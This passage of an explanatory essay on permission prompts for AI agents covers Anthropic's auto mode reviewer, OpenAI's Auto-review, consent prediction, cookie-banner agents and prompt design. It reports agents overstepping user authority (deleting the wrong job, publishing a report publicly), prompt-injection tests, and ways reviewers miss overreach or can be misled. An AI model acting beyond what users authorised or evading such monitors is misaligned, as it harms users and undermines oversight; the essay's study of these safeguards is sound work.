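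Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, including most typed commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. In the design Anthropic described in March 2026, the reviewer first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it blocks an action, it reconsiders the same material step by step and may then allow the action. Most actions pass the quick check, so the slower one rarely runs.

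The reviewer judges what an action would do and whether the user authorised it. Its instructions are to judge a command by its effect rather than its wording. If the agent writes and runs a script, the reviewer considers what the script does, which a user couldn't tell from a prompt showing only the script's name. The reviewer also treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job whose name looked most similar. The user had authorised a cancellation, but perhaps not that one, so the reviewer should block it.

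The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it opens. The agent therefore can't persuade the reviewer to approve something, and hostile text on a web page doesn't reach the reviewer directly. In Anthropic's tests of other designs, a reviewer that read everything was worse at spotting overreach, while one that read only the actions caught the most overreach but blocked things users had plainly asked for. But under the chosen design, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up a job's name or made it up.

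After a block, Claude receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer method instead of working around the refusal. This resembles the fuller kind of refusal that Salerno and colleagues recommended for prompts. If the block was wrong, Claude usually needs only one more attempt, and the session continues.

Claude Code still asks the user for permission in some cases. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to ordinary prompts until the user approves one. It also asks when the user has written an "ask" rule, and the first time the agent opens a file outside its working folders. If the reviewer doesn't return a decision, the action doesn't run.

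The user can change the reviewer's decisions by what she says during the session. According to Anthropic's documentation, telling Claude "don't push" makes the reviewer block uploads to a shared project, even ones it would normally allow. Permission has to be more specific than a prohibition. To let the agent overwrite a project's shared history, the user must name the branch, so "you can force-push" is not enough. Her approval then covers one action, unless she says it is lasting. Such an approval is much narrower than clicking "always allow" for a whole tool.

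### The error rates of March

Anthropic first tested auto mode on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions. Auto mode blocked 0.4 percent of them, or about 40. Anthropic then tested it on 52 real cases of overreach, taken from sessions where an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it later. Auto mode missed 17 percent, or about nine. It also missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

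Anthropic's quick check alone would have missed only 6.6 percent of the overreach, but it would have blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary actions. Adding the slower check prevented about 810 wrong blocks in every 10,000 ordinary actions, but let through roughly another tenth of the overreach.

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The sample also leaves out overreach that neither the employee nor the later checks caught, and those cases may be harder for a model to spot too.

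In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the project's history. The user had authorised tidying in some sense, but had not mentioned anything so drastic. In other cases, the reviewer took approval of one earlier action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

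In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful, a reviewer with these error rates would let through three or four harmful requests and block about four harmless ones. The careful user in that example let through two and the careless user 17. Anthropic similarly said in March that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who skip every prompt, but arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully.

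The results depend heavily on how clearly the user has said what the agent may do. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on tasks that deliberately left the limits of the agent's authority unclear. Auto mode missed 81 percent of the overreach, though the researchers caution that this workload is very different from Anthropic's.

### Does a human add anything?

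By August, Anthropic could compare the reviewer with people. It gave auto mode the same 1,053 dangerous commands of which its paid testers had caught 13.6 percent, and auto mode blocked 937, or 89.0 percent. Its rate stayed level however long the session had lasted. Anthropic also reported how many commands only one of them caught, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
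|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Suppose a command could run only if both the reviewer and the tester approved it. The combined catch rate would be

(937 + 6) / 1,053 = 89.6%

Adding the human would raise the catch rate by only about half a percentage point, at the price of bringing back every prompt.

The testers were also least useful where the reviewer failed. They refused 14.6 percent of the commands it blocked but only six of the 116 it missed, or 5.2 percent. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16. In Tang and colleagues' study of manipulative websites, human supervisors likewise did worst on the tasks where the agent had stopped to ask for help.

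An attentive user could add much more. If the reviewer catches a share r of harmful commands, and the user catches a share h of those it misses, together they catch

r + (1 − r)h

Yan's participants blocked about 60 percent of overreach when they decided on every action. If the user also stopped 60 percent of what the reviewer missed (h), the combined rate would be 95.6 percent. If her catch rate fell on those commands in the same proportion as the testers' did, h would be about 23 percent and the combined rate 91.5 percent. She may also have information that the reviewer can't get, such as whether a folder is a spare copy. Anthropic's testers had little such information, because the projects weren't theirs.

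But the reviewer would make it harder for her to stay attentive. If 20 of 1,000 requests are harmful and the reviewer catches 89 percent of them, only about one in 450 of the requests left for her is harmful, compared with one in 50 before. The low-prevalence effect suggests that she would miss a larger share of them. She might also trust a request more because it had already passed a check. A second reader is therefore most valuable on the few actions where a mistake would do serious harm, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

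The evidence from real work also favours auto mode, though less decisively. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, 2.4 percent in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 6.3 percent with manual approval. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The safety system may also have flagged auto mode sessions more readily for minor problems, which would lower the share with serious harm even if auto mode prevented nothing.

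Outside companies tested the reviewer against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used the results to strengthen auto mode. The reviewer's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent across two sets of attacks, one of which Anthropic never saw. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But the attacks succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time even with auto mode off, so the agents' own resistance accounts for nearly all of this result.

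### OpenAI's reviewer at the edge of the sandbox

OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex in April 2026. The agent works inside a sandbox, and when it needs to do something outside, a separate Codex agent decides whether to allow it, instead of the user. OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the limits of the sandbox stay the same. Anthropic's reviewer doesn't read the agent's explanations, but OpenAI's reads the agent's updates to the user and the results of its actions, and it can look up missing facts.

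*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval, but the reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. In four of those seven, the agent found a safer way to continue, so users answered only three questions. Most of the reduction in risk here comes from the sandbox, and the reviewer removes most of the interruptions that the sandbox would otherwise cause.

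In a sample of requests that OpenAI's own users had approved, the reviewer approved 99.1 percent. Anthropic treated its users' 97 percent approval rate as a sign of careless clicking, but Trębacz and colleagues present the reviewer's higher rate as a sign that it causes users little trouble. If some of OpenAI's users approved by reflex, the reviewer's agreement with them is weak evidence of good judgment.

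The catch rates are more informative. OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3 percent of synthetic cases of overreach. It refused 99.3 percent of synthetic prompt-injection cases in three categories, and 90.2 percent when the test included other categories such as destructive deletions. Trębacz and colleagues say most of these extra misses were not serious. In Trajectory Labs' tests, which Anthropic commissioned, attacks on an OpenAI model succeeded 19 percent of the time with full access and 5.8 percent with Auto-review, so the reviewer stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI had released a newer version by the time Anthropic published the result.

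OpenAI acknowledges that its own testers found cases where they could mislead the reviewer, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such a system ever to offer firm guarantees. They also say it can't be relied on to stop an agent that is strategically hiding its intentions, because the request may look harmless. In an account of its own use of Codex, OpenAI describes Auto-review as working "when turned on", whereas Anthropic has made its reviewer the default.

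### Predicting what a user would allow

Both coding reviewers look mainly for danger. Decisions about sharing personal data depend more on the individual, since one person gladly shares her address with a travel agent and another refuses. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that surveyed developers about agent actions, tried to predict these choices in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*.

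The researchers recruited 205 Americans and asked them to imagine training a personal assistant. For each piece of data, participants could answer "always share", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never share". The prediction system combined a language model, which received the person's earlier answers and some facts about her, with a second program that drew on the answers of people with similar habits, as programs that recommend films do.

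The system predicted 85.1 percent of 7,563 decisions correctly. Participants had said yes in 69.3 percent of these decisions, so a program that always predicted yes would have been right that often. Without any of a person's past answers, the system scored 66.9 percent. It wrongly predicted consent for 15.2 percent of the refusals, or roughly 350 of 2,319. In each of these cases, an agent following the prediction would have shared data that the person had said it must never share.

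The system can avoid many of these errors by answering only when it is confident. At a strict setting, its accuracy rose to 94.4 percent, but it answered only 25.9 percent of requests and would have sent the rest to the user. It was most accurate on data people rarely disagree about. It predicted every decision about fitness goals correctly, but only 59.1 percent of those about payment details, where it mostly refused requests that people would have allowed.

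Wu and colleagues tested the system only on "always" and "never" answers. On average, participants gave these answers to fewer than half of the requests. For the rest, they asked the assistant to check with them next time. An automated reviewer that also answers the remaining requests may correctly guess what people would say, but these are the requests people said they wanted to decide themselves.

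A model that learns from people's past choices also learns their mistakes. Wu and colleagues included some requests for data the task didn't need. When participants wrongly believed the data was necessary, they shared it 78 percent of the time. A model that copied their habits perfectly would overshare just as often. It could spare people the work of answering, but to protect them from careless answers, it would need an independent check on whether a request makes sense.

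### Agents and cookie banners

Some agents already give consent for their users, though no one designed them to do it well. In *Invisible Consent*, Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues (2026) sent agents built on six language models to imitation websites where a cookie banner blocked the page until the agent dealt with it. They ran 24,120 trials, varying the banner, the task and the agent's instructions. The user had asked for something else, such as the weather, and would not normally notice that the agent had answered a banner.

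When agents with no special instructions answered the cookie banner, they accepted cookies 84.5 percent of the time, usually because accepting was the easiest way to get on with the task. On an ordinary banner the rate was 92 percent, while people in Farronato and colleagues' field experiment accepted all cookies a little over half the time. The banners were different, so the comparison is rough, but letting an agent choose could clearly lead to more tracking than choosing in person.

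Telling agents to refuse all cookies helped a great deal, but they still accepted them 14.4 percent of the time. The rate ranged from 1.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 to 46.7 percent for GPT-4o-mini. Both models are now old, and newer ones may obey more reliably. One banner also had no button for refusing, so an agent that had to get past it could hardly obey.

The banner's design influenced agents much as it influences people. Without special instructions, agents accepted cookies 98.7 percent of the time when the boxes were already ticked, but only 24.6 percent when the banner explained the consequences. Saito and colleagues suspect that such consent would not be specific and informed, as the GDPR requires. The trackers would start anyway, because the website receives the same signal as it would from a person who had thought about the choice.

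Freiberger (2026), in *The Privacy Guardian Agent*, proposes an agent designed to do this job. It would build a profile from a short self-assessment of how much the user knows and cares about privacy. For a relaxed user, it might accept audience-measurement cookies on news sites, while for a strict user it would refuse all third-party tracking. The agent would compare each site's privacy policy with the profile and settle routine cases itself. If the policy was ambiguous or the risk high, it would ask the user and explain what was unclear. It might also suggest a different site if even the minimum consent looked too risky.

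Users could look up the agent's reasons and overrule it, which Saito and colleagues' agents gave them no real opportunity to do. But the proposal is untested, and the agent would have to keep a sensitive record of its user's habits and concerns. Freiberger wants that record to stay on the user's own device. He leaves open who is responsible when the agent misreads a policy. To stay within the GDPR, he would treat the agent as an aid to the user's decisions rather than as the user's legal representative. That is hard to reconcile with an agent that settles most banners before the user sees them.

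### Guessing a yes and having one

Supporters of automated review can point out that a model doesn't get tired or bored. They can also argue that it's only fair to compare it with what users actually do, since many had already switched off their prompts or written rules that made them pointless. Anthropic gives the example of Gusto, a company that adopted auto mode because fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks. About 10 percent of Gusto's sessions since mid-May have included a block.

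Simon Willison (2026), an independent software developer, accepted on his weblog that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he objected that 11 percent of the dangerous commands got through, and he wanted independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. A shared reviewer that misjudges some type of command may also do so for all of its users at once, a risk that does not arise when tired users each decide for themselves.

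Other critics object that people can't see the reviewer at work. Wang and colleagues argue that users can't tell how far to trust a safeguard they never notice, and can't find out why it blocked a harmless action. Auto mode partly meets this objection by listing the actions it has blocked. But the list doesn't show the actions it wrongly approved, which are the more dangerous mistakes.

Even a reviewer that never made a mistake would be guessing the user's consent without getting it. Suppose a man borrows his neighbour's ladder whenever he is sure she would agree, and he is right every time. She may not mind, but she has had no chance to refuse, or to say that she needs the ladder back by six. Wu and colleagues' system would put an agent in the same position. A correct prediction means that the user probably won't object. That is a good reason not to ask her before sharing her taste in films,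 but the agent should still ask before passing on her passport number.

Instead, auto mode mostly checks whether the user's own words cover the action, as an assistant does when her boss tells her to book a hotel and the only free room costs twice the usual price. The boss has actually consented to something, and the assistant has to work out how far that consent goes. This is easier to defend than guessing, because users can widen or narrow their consent by speaking more clearly. But auto mode can read too much into a vague instruction, as it did in most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March.

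A user can also consent to the delegation itself. If she decides that a model should handle her routine requests, its decisions rest on a real choice, although a very broad one. In OpenAI's version, that choice can override a later one. A user can approve a refused action for one more attempt, but the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse if OpenAI's policy doesn't let users overrule it on that type of action. In those cases, the reviewer is enforcing safety rules more than representing the user.

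The case for delegation is weaker when people never chose it. The first time auto mode starts by default, Claude Code shows a notice with a link to the documentation, and people who carry on working are treated as having accepted the reviewer, as they would be under notice-and-choice. Auto mode seems to protect the average user better than her own clicking does, and she can return to manual approval with a keystroke. These are good reasons to make it the default, but they don't show that she agreed to it.

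### How far practice has overtaken the critics

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues wrote that no deployed system relied on a language model alone to determine whether an action was safe. Their survey covered 21 systems as of April, when users still had to switch on auto mode. By their count, none of the systems checked actions against a model's interpretation of what the user intended. They treated the companies' reliance on human approval, limits and rules as large-scale evidence that human participation was more reliable than automated judgment.

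Auto mode does roughly that. By late November it was the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, and Anthropic had announced in late October that it would become the default in most of its other apps. One model's approval is now normally enough for an action that reaches the reviewer. Wang and colleagues' statement is still true of the system as a whole, because the user's "never" rules apply in every mode and repeated blocks bring back the prompts. Claude Code also starts in manual mode when it runs as part of an automated process. But one of the main examples in their argument from industry practice no longer supports it.

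The change in practice doesn't prove that automated review is safe, any more than the earlier practice proved that people were reliable. Companies also benefit when agents work without stopping. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode deliver about 25 percent more code changes, though more enthusiastic users may have adopted it sooner.

Wang and colleagues also made two arguments that they think will hold however good models become. The first is that using one language model to guard another is circular, because an attack that fools the agent may also fool its guard. Anthropic's design reduces this risk by keeping outside text away from the reviewer, and the results against prompt injection are encouraging. The second is that users' instructions often leave out information that no model can supply. When someone says "clean up old branches", even a perfect model can't tell whether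 they mean the branches on their own machine or the ones shared with colleagues.

A reviewer doesn't need the answer, though, if it can detect that the question is open and stop the action. The question could then go to the user, but Yan's participants approved nearly half of the overreach that the automated reviewer passed to them. Anthropic's reviewer usually sends the agent to look for a safer method first. This avoids a hurried yes from the user, but the only person who knows which branches she meant may not hear that there was any doubt.

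## Asking fewer and better questions

Only the user knows which branches she wanted deleted, so the agent still has to ask her some questions, however good the automated reviewer is. Designers can have the agent ask less often, either by covering larger pieces of work with each question or by asking only about actions that matter. They can also choose better moments to ask and present each question so that people read it.

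### Approving plans

A coding agent can present a plan before it starts work and ask for approval once. Instead of twenty prompts, a programmer might see a few lines: find out why the login page is slow, change how it fetches data, update the tests, remove old code. Answering fewer requests reduces fatigue, and approving a plan suits people who can't judge commands but know what they want done.

Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of individual requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they read plans more closely. This is plausible because users see a plan while they are still thinking about the task and before the agent has done work that a refusal would waste. But they may also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring another way to do the task.

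A plan also contains more to object to. Suppose a user has a 3 percent chance of objecting to any single decision, and a plan contains 16 independent decisions. The chance that she objects to at least one is

1 − 0.97^16 ≈ 39%

She would reject plans 13 times as often as prompts without reading them any more carefully. The exact match is a coincidence, because real plans vary in length and their steps depend on one another, but the two rejection rates still aren't comparable. To compare plans and prompts fairly, researchers could plant a harmful step in some plans and count how many people notice it, as Anthropic did with prompts.

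Plans fail when they are vague. "Remove old code" could cover a deletion that the programmer would have refused if she had seen it. The agent may also depart from a good plan. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people use commercial agents and found that the most common error was a mismatch between the action an agent listed and what it did. One agent logged that it had clicked 4 July as the start of a trip, but the screenshot showed 9 July, so a traveller who had approved a correct plan would still have had the wrong dates.

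### When to check the work

Most of the agents that Zhou and colleagues reviewed worked through a whole task and left the user to check the result. Seven of the eight participants disliked this. They didn't want to check every step either, and one said that if they had to, "I'd rather do it myself".

When a result was wrong, participants usually went back through the agent's steps from the beginning, found the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. Zhou and colleagues turned this routine into a scheduling problem. For each possible checkpoint, their model calculates

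time to check + Σ (chance that step m is the first mistake) × (time to find it, correct it and redo the work from step m)

and adds the expected time for the rest of the task. It works backwards from the last step to find the checkpoints with the lowest total.

One of their tasks had 12 image-editing steps, each taking 10 seconds with a 91 percent chance of success. The chance of getting all 12 right is 0.91^12, or 32 percent. If the agent makes a mistake at step 2 and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo 11 steps, which takes 110 seconds. If she checks after step 4, it redoes three steps in 30 seconds. But if the first mistake comes at step 12, checking after step 4 saves no time.

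Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people and simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Scheduled checks cut the average task time by 13.5 percent, from 265 seconds with a single check at the end to 229. They shortened tasks by about 29 percent when the agent's mistake came early and 2 percent when it came in the middle, but lengthened them by 4.5 percent when it came late. Each check also took 38 percent less time, because people had fewer steps to consider. Thirty-nine participants preferred the scheduled checks.

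The experiment shows that a few checks can be better than one, but it didn't compare them with a prompt for every action. Sessions lasted about 15 minutes, which is too short to show whether people would still read the checks after a month. Participants also expected fewer checks on tasks that looked easy, such as shopping, even though agents often failed at them. A schedule based on real error rates may therefore annoy people on the tasks where they most need checks.

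A more serious limitation is that the model minimises time, not harm, and assumes that the agent can redo any mistake. An agent can send a confidential file to the wrong client in a second, and resending it to the right one would not undo the disclosure. Using the model would also lead to fewer checks as agents improve. If each of the 12 steps had a 99 percent chance of success, the whole task would succeed 89 percent of the time, but the remaining mistakes might be just as harmful. Zhou and colleagues leave compulsory checks before high-stakes actions to future work.

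A permission request can also come at a bad moment. The Register (2016) reported on a university study in which about 90 percent of people dismissed legitimate messages that appeared at distracting moments. The researchers advised showing messages at natural breaks, such as just after someone finishes watching a video. An agent could hold a question until its user stops typing. This helps with divided attention, which can lead a user to mishandle even the first prompt of the day. But the agent needs other work to do while it waits, and a user who returns to ten saved-up questions may approve them all at once.

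### Asking only about what matters

Software can sort actions by how much harm they might do and whether anyone could undo it. Anthropic used such a scale to grade Claude Code sessions. A score of 0 meant a fully reversible change in the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. A product could use similar grades to decide which actions need a permission prompt.

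Asking is worthwhile if

q × h × D > c

where q is the chance that the action is a mistake, h is the chance that the user would catch it, D is the damage left after she has undone what she can, and c is the cost of asking her. Suppose asking costs 10 cents and she catches 60 percent of mistakes. An edit to a file with a saved copy has a 1 in 50 chance of being wrong, but restoring the file takes only a dollar's worth of her time. Asking about it is worth 1.2 cents. Deleting the only copy of her photos has a 1 in 500 chance of being wrong and would cost her $2,000, so that question is worth $2.40. Even if she caught only 13.6 percent of mistakes, as Anthropic's testers did, it would be worth 54 cents.

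Suppose a freelance translator lets an agent run her office for a day, and it takes 60 actions:

| Action | Times | If it's a mistake | Can she undo it? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail, invoices and calendar | 31 | Nothing changes | Nothing to undo | Runs |
| File documents and draft replies | 22 | A misplaced file or a poor draft | Yes | Runs |
| Move old newsletters to the bin | 3 | A lost message | Yes, for 30 days | Runs, with a log entry |
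| Reschedule a call with a colleague | 2 | Mild annoyance | Mostly | Runs, with a log entry |
| Send a client a quote for 1,800 euros | 1 | She may have to honour a wrong price | No | Asks |
| Permanently delete last year's project folder | 1 | She loses work she can't replace | No | Asks |

Approving every action would take her 12 minutes at 12 seconds a prompt. With sorting, she could spend half a minute on each of the two decisions and finish in one minute. Sorting addresses fatigue and also gives her less reason to believe the prompts are never worth reading. The log takes none of her time during the day, but it protects her newsletters only if she opens it within 30 days.

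Sorting fails most obviously when the software misjudges the risk, because the same command can be harmless or disastrous depending on the circumstances. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. Anthropic's reviewer now checks whether code is going somewhere public or private. Before a command that could discard changes, it also checks whether the project has work not yet saved to its history. A system that sorts permission prompts would need similar information.

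If the software wrongly classifies an action as safe, the user never gets a question, so reading carefully won't help her. A cautious design would treat an action as irreversible unless it could confirm that the action could be undone, though this would mean more prompts. It would also have to evaluate actions together, since an agent can leak a file through a series of ordinary steps.

In April 2026, Wang and colleagues found that none of the 21 deployed systems they surveyed used the risk-based screening that researchers had proposed. Auto mode's exemptions for reading files and editing the project folder are a simpler version of that screening.

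### Effects instead of commands

A prompt can state what an action will do. Most people learn more from "Deletes 214 photos. No other copy exists" than from the command that deletes them. The message also shows whether the action is reversible, which Salerno and colleagues recommend making clearer. This helps users who would otherwise approve because they don't understand the request.

The statement should come from software that has examined the files, since the agent's own account may be wrong. Some actions have no reliable short description. If a script downloads and runs another program, the honest wording is that the effects are unknown, and users who often see this warning will learn to ignore it.

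Even a clear statement doesn't help people who don't look at it. In the first experiment in *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013), people who thought they were reviewing online games reached a site that seemed to require a Microsoft program. The installation dialog named the publisher as either Microsoft or "Miicr0s0ft". With an ordinary dialog, 63 percent installed the program from the real company and 61 percent installed it from the fake one.

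### Warnings that change their appearance

Changing how a warning looks is meant to counter habituation. Anderson and colleagues used brain scans to compare 12 variations in a single session. The four that held attention best were adding a symbol, turning the background red, and making the warning jiggle or zoom as it appeared. In the later app-store experiment, Vance and colleagues created 16 variations, half of them animated, and gave each student a new set of four every four days.

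The benefit lasted for the full three weeks of that experiment, although students with changing warnings also became less careful. In Vance and colleagues' statistical model, each warning a student had already seen cut the odds of refusing a risky app by about 1.2 percent if the warnings changed, compared with 2.7 percent if they looked the same. The odds would halve after

ln 2 / 0.027 ≈ 26 identical warnings

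ln 2 / 0.012 ≈ 58 changing warnings

At about five warnings a day, the changing design delays the halving from the second week to the third. A coding agent can produce 58 prompts in an afternoon. If the same rates applied, the delay would last only a few hours, and users would have no night's rest between prompts to recover their attention.

Designers might do better to reserve an unusual appearance for the few requests that matter. Vance and colleagues found in *The Fog of Warnings* that people carry their inattention to routine notifications over to warnings that resemble them, so a payment request should look different from a request to open a file. The contrast will fade if every request looks unusual, and this approach depends on the software judging the risk correctly.

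### Pauses and small tasks

Bravo-Lillo and colleagues also tested dialogs that disabled the risky button until the person had waited or done something. One design combined a moving highlight with a five-second wait, and another made people retype the important text. In a second experiment, a game asked for permission either to store a cookie, which was harmless, or to access every file on the computer. The table shows how many people said yes:

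| Request | Ordinary dialog | Highlight and wait | Retyping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install from Microsoft | 63% | 60% | 60% |
| Install from "Miicr0s0ft" | 61% | 31% | 32% |
| Store a cookie | 57% | 36% | 23% |
| Access all files | 51% | 27% | 7% |

In the installation experiment, both designs halved the dangerous approvals and barely affected the safe ones. In the permissions experiment, they also made people less likely to approve the harmless request. The groups that had to wait or retype in that experiment had fewer than 40 people each, so the percentages are rough. But friction can evidently make people refuse more without making them much better at telling good requests from bad. If a pause led an agent's user to refuse many useful actions, she might soon switch the pause off.

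These designs also worked better after heavy repetition. In the experiment where only 14 percent of people noticed a change in an ordinary dialog's text, between 44 and 74 percent noticed it when the dialog forced a pause or a small task. Retyping worked best. Only 15 percent noticed the change when the text was yellow on a black background, a design that had done well in the installation experiment. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues found that another task, swiping the mouse across the text, took people a median of 37 seconds the first time but less than five once they had learned it. Even then, it added three or four seconds each time, or 10 to 13 minutes over 200 prompts.

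A task that takes people under five seconds may itself become automatic, but the evidence conflicts. In *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues found that repetition did not make people less likely to notice a change in the text in the two designs that made them interact with it. In the design that required swiping, 58 percent noticed the change after one exposure and 55 percent after 20. Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment in *Replication* and found that the share fell with repetition, from 55 to 37 percent. Some people had apparently learned to swipe without reading, but those who swiped still noticed the change much more often than those shown an ordinary dialog, of whom 15 percent noticed after 20 exposures.

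Busse and colleagues then ran a new version with 1,236 people, in which swiping offset nearly all the extra mistakes that came with 20 repetitions. Friction therefore seems to wear off more slowly than a plain warning, at least over a few minutes. None of these experiments had people swipe every day for weeks, as users of an agent might.

The new version also offered some participants a bonus they could lose. They earned up to 50 cents for opening messages from a trusted sender and lost all of it if they opened one from an unknown sender. Wrong answers fell by 12 to 14 percentage points. People who lost more money the first time were also slightly more careful afterwards. This supports the view that some inattention comes from a belief that mistakes don't matter, and suggests that experiments without consequences make people look more careless than they are. An agent's maker can't impose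 such penalties, but it can reserve pauses and tasks for actions where a mistake would have consequences for the user.

### Number matching

In login systems, a small task can do more than slow people down. Many services ask users to approve a login on their phone after someone enters their password. An attacker who has stolen the password can send repeated requests until the owner taps "approve" out of fatigue or by mistake. The prompt may also give the owner little information to help her recognize an attacker. *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare and Confirm Method* (2025) notes that LastPass's prompt doesn't show where a login comes from.

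With number matching, the login screen displays a number that the account owner must enter on her phone. According to *Implementing Number Matching*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, this counters fatigue in two ways. She can't approve a login without seeing the screen that requested it, and sending more prompts gains the attacker little because each has its own number. If the number has two digits, an owner who types one at random will let the attacker in only about once in 100 attempts. The protection doesn't depend on careful reading, but it fails if the attacker phones her, poses as technical support and tells her what to type.

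Making users copy a number would help much less with an agent's prompts. When an attacker tries to log in, the number appears on the attacker's screen, where the account owner can't see it. An agent's requests come from the user's own system, so she would see the number whether or not the action was sensible. For a similar reason, Microsoft accepts a plain yes or no for logins to some of its mobile apps when the app is on the same phone as the authenticator, because the prompt appears only on the device that started the login.

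An agent's equivalent would have to ask about something the user knows and the agent might have got wrong. Before a payment, for example, the software could hide the price and ask her to type the most she expects to pay. If she types 150 euros and the agent is about to spend 240, the payment stops. She couldn't answer by copying, as participants could when they retyped text in Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' experiments. But she might get used to typing a high figure. The method also works only when she has an expectation to compare, and few people could say in advance what a script called setup.py should do.

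## What an unread approval authorises

Some users will approve even a well-designed prompt without reading it, and someone then has to work out what they agreed to. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to tidy a project. Over an afternoon she approves 39 harmless commands, reading each one less carefully than the last. The fortieth would delete a folder from a server her team shares. The prompt shows the folder's name and location, but not that her colleagues still need it or that no other copy exists. She clicks yes within a second, and four people lose a week's work.

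Whether she authorised the deletion and who should answer for it are separate questions. Contract lawyers and medical ethicists have long argued about agreements that people don't read or think about. Applying their views to the deleted folder takes some extrapolation, because they were not writing about permission prompts.

### The duty to read

According to *The Duty to Read the Unreadable* (2019), American contract law generally holds people to the written terms of their contracts whether or not they read them, a doctrine known as the duty to read. Even the Chief Justice of the Supreme Court doesn't read online agreements, but courts routinely apply the doctrine to them.

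*The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* compares the duty to read to assumption of risk, the rule in accident law that people who knowingly face a danger may be unable to sue over it. A buyer who could have read the terms but didn't takes the risk that they are bad. The article quotes an old judgment about a man who had filled in and signed a company's printed form. The judge said that anyone who signs such a form must know it has a purpose. A signer might avoid being bound if he were blind and nobody had told him what the form said, but not if he didn't even claim to have been deceived.

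The rule has a sensible purpose. A company can't know what a customer was thinking when she signed. If she could cancel any agreement by saying she hadn't read it, careless people would have more rights than careful ones. This argument looks even stronger for a permission prompt than for a privacy policy, since the programmer needed only a few seconds to read the command.

But the duty to read probably doesn't apply to the prompt. LexisNexis' *Drafting Blunder*, which advises lawyers who write contracts, warns that nobody has a duty to read a document that isn't a contract, even if it contains a contractual term. The programmer thought she was answering a question about her work. She did accept a contract when she signed up for the agent, and a clause in it that made her responsible for every action she approved would be more likely to bind her. Plaut and Bartlett note that clicking "I agree"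 is enough to form such a contract, and that courts rarely strike out terms as unconscionable, or grossly unfair.

The comparison with assumption of risk also helps the programmer, because that defence usually requires that the person knew about the danger, and nothing in the prompt showed that the folder was in use. Contract law is more one-sided because, as *The Duty to Read the Unreadable* points out, consumers have a duty to read but companies generally have no duty to write anything readable. An agent's maker could exploit the same imbalance by showing an obscure command and blaming the user for not understanding it.

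### Blanket assent

In *The Common Law Tradition* (1960), the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn argued that someone who signs a standard form specifically agrees to the few terms she has bargained over and to the general type of deal. In his view, she also gives "blanket assent" to the rest of the form, except for any terms that are unreasonable or undermine the ones she bargained for. Hillman and Rachlinski conclude in *Standard Form Contracting in the Electronic Age* that courts should apply this theory to internet contracts as well as paper ones, together with the existing rules against unconscionable terms and terms that defeat a customer's reasonable expectations.

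*Toward a Fairer Model of Consumer Assent to Standard Form Contracts* (Barnes, 2007) defends a similar rule from the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law. Under this rule, a term is not part of the agreement if the company has reason to believe the customer would not have agreed had she known about it. Plaut and Bartlett give an example that might fail this test. The licence for McAfee's antivirus software once banned customers from publishing reviews of it without permission, which few people buying virus protection would expect.

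The programmer had asked for a tidier project. Her blanket assent would cover moving files and clearing temporary folders, but not destroying work her colleagues needed. A court could reach this conclusion without knowing whether she had read the prompt, which would be hard to prove either way.

However, Llewellyn was writing about fine print, and the prompt covered only the deletion, so the maker could say that she had agreed to it specifically. This would be convincing if the agent asked her one question a day. But by the fortieth request of the afternoon, each prompt had become more like one clause in a long form. The case for treating her yes as blanket assent therefore gets stronger the more often the agent asks.

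### Agreement out of habit

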